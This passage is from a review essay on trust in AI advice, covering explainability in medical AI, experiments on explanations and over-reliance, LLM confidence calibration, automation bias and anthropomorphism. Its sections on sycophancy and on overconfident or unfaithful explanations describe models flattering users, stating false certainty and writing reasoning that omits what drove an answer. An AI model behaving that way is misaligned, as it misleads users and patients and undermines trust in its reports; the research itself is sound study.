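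Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, makes this argument about hospitals and describes a case where users seem to have trusted an opaque system too little. In Copenhagen, a neural network listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. The dispatchers who received alerts apparently tended to neglect them.

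Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations could have played an essential role, since the dispatchers could not tell whether an alert was right. This is plausible, but nobody has studied their reasons. The network also produced a relatively high number of false alerts, and a dispatcher who noticed this could have ignored its alerts for that reason alone.

The argument also assumes that people who see a system's reasons can tell good ones from bad ones. In experiments, people's ability to do this has depended on the task.

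### Trust without looking inside

Durán and Formanek argue that people can justifiably believe a computer's results without following its steps. They adapt *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated the theory with an espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make a good cup by luck, but a reliable one that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works to expect that.

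Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, uses four sources of evidence that a program is reliable. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program carries out its mathematics correctly and comparing its results with observations. The second is robustness analysis, which examines whether models built in different ways give the same result. For example, one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other linked populations. The third source is the record of past successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

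A traditional reliabilist would say that a doctor is justified in believing a reliable program even if nobody can show that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require anyone who relies on a particular test of the program to have reasons to think that the test is reliable. This seems right for medicine, but it creates a chain in which the software's reliability rests on a validation study, the study's reliability rests on laboratory diagnoses, and so on. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

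Medicine has long relied on drugs and devices that their users don't understand. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports the argument that doctors used aspirin successfully without knowing how it worked. Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually learn to trust the device.

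Durán and Jongsma also doubt that tools for interpreting a black box provide the transparency their supporters want. Such a tool is often a second program that produces a simplified picture of the first, for example a heatmap of the areas that mattered most in an image. The user finds the picture appealing and believes without proof that it shows what happened inside the first program. Unless someone can justify that belief, the tool has only moved the opacity from one program to another.

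In an Alzheimer's study that Hildt describes, researchers trained three networks to classify brain scans by stage of dementia, and each was right more than 82% of the time. They then used LIME, a common tool that approximates a complicated model with a simpler one, to find which brain regions had influenced each network's classifications. The regions it identified overlapped but differed between the networks. The networks may have used different regions, or some of the approximations may have been wrong, and a doctor looking at one of these explanations could not tell which.

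This objection does not apply to a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a short checklist that adds up points, because the model is its own explanation. Reliabilists also cannot easily use the regress against their opponents, since their own view faces an unresolved regress.

### Where each side is strongest

Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. A user with enough suitable test cases can measure directly whether the model does what they need, without understanding how it works. A strong model that nobody understands may also deserve more trust than a weak one that everyone does. Understanding is not sufficient because a person can follow every step of a scoring rule and still not know how often it is right about patients like theirs.

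Being able to run a model freely is enough to test it only if someone also knows the right answers and has cases like those it will be used on. Shen accepts that these are often missing and that interpretability can then help, because it may need less data and may reveal problems nobody had thought to specify. Suppose a hospital photographs suspicious moles in a brighter room than ordinary ones, and the software has learned to respond to the brightness. It could pass thousands of tests at that hospital and fail at the next. A reliable interpretability method might reveal the problem from a few images.

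Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a case that poses a problem for both sides. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that the researchers still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face.

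Durán concludes from the case that pointing to a network's inner functions cannot justify its output, and that high accuracy alone cannot either. Evidence of reliability must also show that the method fits established science and that the scientific community has reason to accept it. Under these requirements reliabilism does not have to approve the classifier, but it moves closer to its opponents' position, because its objection is now that a face is the wrong sort of reason for the conclusion. Durán concedes in a footnote that explanation tools might help to show this by revealing that the network used nothing relevant to crime.

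The argument for reliabilism is strongest where people can test a system on the kinds of cases it will handle and learn the results, as they can with electrocardiograms. Opacity matters more where errors are rare, conditions change or no one learns the right answer. People can learn little about a particular case from an overall success rate, although testing can provide finer detail. For example, recording a program's errors by type of mole could reveal a weakness on unusual moles, even if no one can see how the program works.

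Durán and Jongsma stress that even when physicians are justified in believing a result, they still have to consider whether acting on it is desirable. For example, a reliable forecast of how a tumour will respond to treatment doesn't show whether the patient would accept the side effects.

### Explanations that persuade

If people can't tell good advice from bad because the AI is opaque, explanations should lead them to accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice. Early experiments could not test this well because the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them rely on it more also raised their scores.

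Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same with book reviews, and answering the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the law questions, it was a short argument adapted from an exam-preparation book.

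On beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations produced no significant further improvement in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it by nearly as much when the AI was wrong.

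Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may then have learned to rely on it less. The researchers also showed people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with its uncertain recommendations but did not significantly improve their final answers.

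The same pattern appeared with a language model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge difficult claims based on Wikipedia. Some saw an explanation from an early version of ChatGPT, and others saw ten passages from Wikipedia.

| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
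| Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Passages and explanations were equally good on average, and reading an explanation took one minute instead of two and a half. But where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help at all, which the average doesn't show. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 16 people, and the model is long out of date, but the difference between the last two rows is large.

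### Explanations that make checking easier

Some explanations do help people reject wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the likely benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone checking an argument about a passage still has to read the passage.

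They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium mazes, highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. It reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, grids of 50 by 50 squares, where following the path until it hit a wall was much easier than solving the maze alone.

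The format of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When the highlighted path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

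These results fit the rule for when a check is worth making. A good explanation reduces the effort of the check, *c*, or raises the chance that it catches an error, *d*. But the researchers had designed every wrong explanation to contain a visible mistake, and medical explanations rarely contain one. If a heatmap shows that the software relied on a ruler beside the mole, the dermatologist has reason to doubt the label. If it highlights the mole, the label could still be wrong, and the dermatologist has to examine the mole as carefully as before. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how people present and interpret them.

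### Sources and contradictions

A language model can support an answer with an explanation or with links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Each answer came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

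| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Only sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which suggests that sources helped people tell the two apart.

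Sources may not always be the better choice. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, explanations would lead to more correct answers than sources once the model was right more than about 75% of the time, because the gain from accepting more right answers would then outweigh the loss from accepting more wrong ones. In medicine the threshold would be higher if a wrongly accepted answer did more harm than a wrongly rejected one.

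Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening the sources may not account for the whole difference. The sources in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users can't take for granted.

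Explanations seem to have reduced people's wish to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it added an explanation, only 27.6% did.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations did not. A contradiction is a useful cue because a reader can notice it without knowing the answer. Only three explanations contained contradictions, however, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Newer models probably contradict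 themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot for readers who rely on this cue.

### Agreeable reasons

Reasons can also attract people when a decision has no right answer. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors discussing everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option.

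Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the other option (40% of cases). They chose the advisor that matched them on both in 31% of cases and the one that matched them only on the recommendation in 29%. The preference weakened when they chose advisors for new tasks without seeing any advice. They refused all three advisors more often as the advisor's role grew, from 12% of cases when they would only consult it to 38% when it would act for them.

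The experiment shows that an advisor's reasons affect whether people want its advice, separately from what it recommends. It cannot show whether reasons help people notice bad advice, because the dilemmas had no right answers. Park and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted an alternative view based on things they cared about, which would be a sensible use of advice. But the researchers had produced a matching argument for each option, so an appeal to a person's values was no evidence of how the advisor reached its recommendation.

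### Why written reasoning is an imperfect window

An explanation can describe why an answer is correct or why a system gave it. Kim and colleagues point out that language models usually give the first kind, which need not reflect the process that produced the answer. To create Theta's explanations for their own study, they told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and it supplied supporting details whether that answer was right or wrong. Si and colleagues likewise had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. At least one of the two arguments had to be wrong, and neither showed how the model would have judged the claim without being told which side to take.

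A language model's explanation of an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. The model computes with large sets of numbers and produces text one small piece at a time, so an explanation written after an answer cannot have caused it. In effect, the model is doing a second task, writing a plausible justification for the answer it has already given. Training can widen the gap between explanation and computation because developers often tune models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations whether or not they describe the computation.

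Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can learn more from this text than from an explanation written afterwards, because the model processes the written steps when it produces the answer, so they can affect the result. But the model's computation may already favour an answer before it writes anything, and the text may leave out something that influenced the answer. For example, a model could be swayed by a user's remark that a mole "is probably nothing" and then write only about the mole's colour and border. Researchers can look for such an influence by removing the remark, or by altering a written step, and checking whether the answer changes, but a doctor can't see it just by reading the reasoning.

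Whether a reader needs to know how a model reached its answer depends on what they want from the explanation. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid however the model found it, so a reader who can check each step doesn't need to know how the model produced it. A doctor who wants to know whether the model will judge the next patient soundly does need to know what led to its answer for this one, and a good argument for that answer is only weak evidence of what led to it.

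Models can also answer without writing out any reasoning first. Users then have only the answer and any justification the model writes afterwards, which they must either check themselves or accept based on the model's track record.

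## Fluent, confident and human-like language

People who cannot check an adviser's answer or track record tend to judge the answer by how the adviser talks. This works fairly well with other people. A pharmacist who explains a drug's dosing in clear, specific sentences has probably studied it, because someone who hadn't would struggle to do so. Pharmacists also lose face if they sound certain and turn out to be wrong, so they have a reason to sound certain only about things they know. Kindness is also some evidence of goodwill, because it takes time.

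A language model can produce all these signs as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, and it has no reputation at stake in the conversation. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed people a chatbot's answer about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. One version gave the correct starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and another gave 500 mg. The wording was otherwise the same, including the closing advice to consult a healthcare professional. Across this question and two others, on gardening and physics, people rated the accuracy of the right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and the wrong ones at 3.63.

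### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A model's computations contain better information about its likely errors than its prose does. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, according to UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025).

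The researchers derived *model confidence* from the probabilities a model computes as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each letter from A to D. If C has the highest probability, at 46%, C is the model's answer and 46% is its confidence. For short-answer trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

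*Human confidence* is the participants' estimate of the chance that the model's answer was right. They saw the question and the model's explanation but none of these probabilities. The two main experiments had 301 participants, who judged 40 answers each. The multiple-choice answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and the trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o. All three models are long out of date.

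Steyvers and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence on two measures. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by the confidence they received and averages the difference between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. If someone gives every answer a 90% chance of being right and 60% are right, the error is 0.30. The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

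| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Human confidence, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Human confidence, wording matched to model confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination, AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Human confidence, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
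| Human confidence, wording matched to model confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the first two rows, and the discrimination gap is the same difference for AUC. Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers picked them to cover all levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right, compared with 63% of the full collection, so a participant who expected its normal performance would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

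The choice of questions is less likely to explain the discrimination gap, because AUC depends only on whether right answers received more confidence than wrong ones, not on how high confidence was overall. With GPT-4o, people were almost as well calibrated as the model but hardly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at this than people who didn't.

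### Longer answers and surer answers

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The remaining versions gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

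Longer explanations made people more confident, whatever the model or type of question, but didn't help them find the errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy, which may be reasonable with a human expert but didn't help here.

The models supplied reasons for whatever degree of certainty the researchers asked for, just as ChatGPT had argued both sides of a claim for Si and colleagues. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible because they are stuck together.

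People did pay attention to the stated certainty, so Steyvers and colleagues proposed matching it to the model's confidence. Their rule pairs low confidence with "not sure", middling confidence with "somewhat sure" and high confidence with "sure". For GPT-3.5, the cut-offs were 65% and 75%. They tested the rule by reanalysing the second experiment rather than running a new one, keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows.

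Those figures look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, which is still an improvement on the default explanations.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could now recognise more of the doubtful answers, but most of them didn't know the subject and couldn't give better ones. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to a dermatologist, who can send the mole to a laboratory.

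### Do a model's words match its probabilities?

Matched wording only works if a model's words follow its internal confidence. Several 2026 papers examine whether they already do. Most use openly available models, since outsiders usually can't read the internal probabilities of commercial ones. None of the models named here is among the strongest of late 2026.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence ratings that 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families gave their answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probabilities the models had computed for the same answers. Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. One reason is that the ratings bunch together. Smaller models often gave an 8 or a 10 whatever the question, so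 their ratings did little to separate good answers from bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the instruction-tuned versions that people chat with, which have also learned to carry out requests. The stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions had an average calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models.

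*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same deterioration in two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. The paper also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depended on who appeared to have given it. Each model saw a question and one of its four options, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user, and had to state how likely the option was to be right. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same option when it appeared as their own reply, depending on how they were asked. The difference ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to 46 for the larger Qwen model.

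Users therefore ask chatbots "Are you sure?" under the conditions in which these models most overstated their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was better calibrated when the answer was presented as the user's own. A user could do this by pasting the answer into a new conversation.

The way a model is asked to answer also affects how often it is overconfident. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B puzzles such as whether a pencil is in the blue box, given that it is in the red, white or blue box and not in the white one. The correct answer is that it might be. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The numerical scores were much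 less reliable in this test, even though they look more precise than a "might".

They also looked inside the model for the cause. Broadly shared parts of the network produced answers that expressed certainty by default, while expressing uncertainty required a small set of features to become active. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected about 94% of the errors in words, but only one of 241 errors in the numerical scores. The study tested a single small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so the mechanism may differ elsewhere.

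### Reasoning models and missing hedges

Models that write out their reasoning might convey their confidence more accurately, since the text gives them room to express doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, using seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen team's QwQ-32B. They scored how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the score with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. They based the first estimate on the network's internal activity and the second on its word probabilities. For the third, they had the model rewrite the same step ten times and counted how often the new version agreed with the original.

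On a scale where 1 means that tone and internal confidence match exactly, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 across three estimates, and QwQ-32B between 0.67 and 0.76. Reasoning training alone did not improve the match, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly did not help these models. The three estimates often disagreed about the same text, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

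Their figures for accuracy and tone don't depend on those estimates, and they are easier to interpret.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 (8B): answers right | How decisive it sounded | QwQ-32B: answers right | How decisive it sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning (LegalBench) | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

The smaller model sounded slightly more decisive on the questions it nearly always got wrong. QwQ-32B sounded less decisive on them, but the difference was far smaller than its drop in accuracy would justify. The decisiveness scores cover the reasoning steps, some of which may have been sound even where the final answer was wrong. Still, a reader could hardly have told the two sets of questions apart by tone.

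Ordinary answers also often give no sign that they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a November study of how often models hedge without being asked, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%). At these rates, about 17 of every 100 answers contain a hedge, and a reader who checked only those would catch 11 of the 44 errors. The study reports an AUC of 0.56 for hedging, close to the 0.54 that participants averaged with long explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

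When a prompt left out what it referred to and the models answered anyway, only 5.7% of their answers included a stated assumption or a note about the missing information.

High stakes may not make a model's language more careful. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

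### How training can reward the wrong tone

Developers could in principle train a model to state its real chances of being right. Suppose that chance is *p* and the model states a probability *f*. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, the penalty is (1 − *f*)² if the answer is right and *f*² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

*p* × (1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*) × *f*²

which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

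If raters also give a small bonus to answers that sound certain, claiming certainty raises a model's expected score whenever the bonus exceeds (1 − *p*)². That threshold is 0.16 for a model with a 60% chance of being right, but only 0.01 for one with a 90% chance. Even a slight preference among raters would therefore be enough to make a model sound certain about answers that are right nine times in ten, including the one in ten that is wrong.

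Much training relies on ratings of this kind. People compare answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model to score well with it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest a further cause, unrelated to raters. Once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, so the explanation is more assertive than the model's probabilities justify.

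Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

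A test that checks only whether a model agrees with the user can miss replies that tell users what they hope to hear. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user but still offers the reassurance they wanted.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one of two experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often. People who talked to the more agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality,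 trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Personal conflicts have no certain right answer, and a Reddit vote is only a rough substitute. But if the agreeable advice was worse, as the researchers believe, people placed more trust in the less trustworthy advice. That trust would fail Jacovi and colleagues' causal test because it came from the agreement itself. Developers who use satisfaction ratings to train or choose models could unintentionally make them more agreeable. A chatbot might also agree with a patient who asks it to confirm that a symptom is harmless, although Cheng and colleagues didn't study medical questions.

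### Which human traits make advice persuasive

Fluent conversation also suggests that there is somebody behind it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Descartes considered the ability to use words appropriately in all kinds of circumstances the only reliable outward sign of thought. That was a workable rule until recently, because no machine could talk this way. They propose the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a human-like mind in text that only resembles what such a mind would write, much as people see faces in clouds. It can happen even to people who know they are using a program. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, already credited it with understanding.

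In earlier experiments, people trusted automated cars more when the cars had a name and a voice. These features could make a car seem more intelligent as well as more alive, and either impression might explain the result. The experiments therefore may not support the common worry that people who attribute a mind to a machine will do what it tells them.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tried to separate the two. They asked 410 people in the United States which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them advice labelled as ChatGPT's, and let them change their answer. Participants also rated how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, which fell into two groups, *intelligence* (including memory, planning and reasoning) and *experience* (including happiness, fear and guilt).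 They answered a separate question about its consciousness.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience, meaning the capacity to feel, took it slightly less often. This may be because people think of emotional beings as less predictable. There was strong evidence against a positive link between believing ChatGPT is conscious and following its advice. That belief did correlate with higher stated trust in ChatGPT in general (*r* = 0.25), another case in which people's ratings and behaviour diverged.

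The intelligence people perceived was no guide to the quality of this advice, which actually came from earlier human participants. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, while the people receiving it were right 62.7% of the time on their own. Those who happened to get more accurate advice were no more likely to accept it, and acceptance did not decline between the first 20 questions and the last 20.

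These are correlations, so the study can't show that making a system seem more intelligent would cause people to follow it. The task was also purely factual, and someone who wants advice about grief may care a lot about whether the adviser can feel. For factual questions, though, removing a chatbot's name or friendly phrases might do little to reduce over-reliance if its fluent answers still make it seem knowledgeable.

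### Stated doubt as a remedy

People respond strongly to how certain a statement sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The mild expression "I'm fairly sure it's" produced the same rate as the neutral "I would answer it's", at 68%.

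*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, but their own answers became more accurate. The improvement seems to have come from people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

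Whether a hedge improves discrimination depends on which answers it appears in. A hedge on every answer would lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. In the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the hedges appeared in answers in which the model had low confidence. Hedging therefore seems to work, but it is difficult to get a model to hedge in the right places. By default, the models in *Wrong with Confidence* gave about three-quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge.

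More detailed uncertainty signals are not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on single words or parts of words, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on single words increased agreement with the AI without helping people detect its errors, possibly because unmarked words seemed to have been checked. Marks on relations led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches, as they relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of outside evidence.

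In the largest experiment, published by Warren and colleagues in October 2026, 5,151 American AI users each saw an answer about labetalol, a snake plant or a physics problem. Some also saw a confidence label ("high" or "low") or a confidence figure (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and a control group saw only the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

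Those labels contained no information, so they could not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, but they show how far people follow such a signal. Participants gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. In the same groups, they gave right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary label therefore shifted ratings as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects are small, and the label raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones.

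Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, and the gap in trust between right and wrong answers became very large. Trust fell furthest when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. A company that adds badly calibrated labels to its chatbot could therefore raise users' trust in wrong answers at first, then lose more trust later, though only from users who find out that the answers were wrong.

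Even an accurate confidence label would need explaining. In interviews, some people took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought 85% of the answer was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings within one conversation. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

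## Why people accept wrong advice without checking

People who believe that a system has already checked its answer see no reason to check it again. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence or to miss problems the machine does not flag. They studied it in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, a person follows wrong advice. For example, software labels a bleeding, irregular mole as harmless, and the dermatologist sends the patient home despite the visible warning signs. In an error of *omission*, a person misses something because the machine raised no alarm. If software that marks suspicious moles on a photograph of a patient's back misses a melanoma, the dermatologist may never examine it.

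People don't always expect to make these errors. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a machine. It makes errors more likely but isn't an error itself. A dermatologist who no longer looks at moles the software hasn't flagged is complacent even in a month when the software misses nothing.

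### Why reliable systems get less attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Watching a machine that is nearly always right takes time from manual work that will go wrong if nobody does it. The same shortage of attention can lead to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, because they may not look for contrary evidence or may look at it too briefly to notice the conflict.

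Both experts and novices were susceptible to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since some training has reduced either commission or omission errors, though which type it reduced has varied.

A more reliable machine can make monitoring worse. Suppose medical software makes 10,000 judgements a year and 5% are wrong. Staff check 80% of them and catch every error in those they check, so they catch 400 of the 500 errors and miss 100. A new version is wrong only 1% of the time. Staff see so few errors that they now check only 10% of its judgements, so they catch 10 of the 100 errors and miss 90. The new version makes one-fifth as many errors, but almost as many reach patients.

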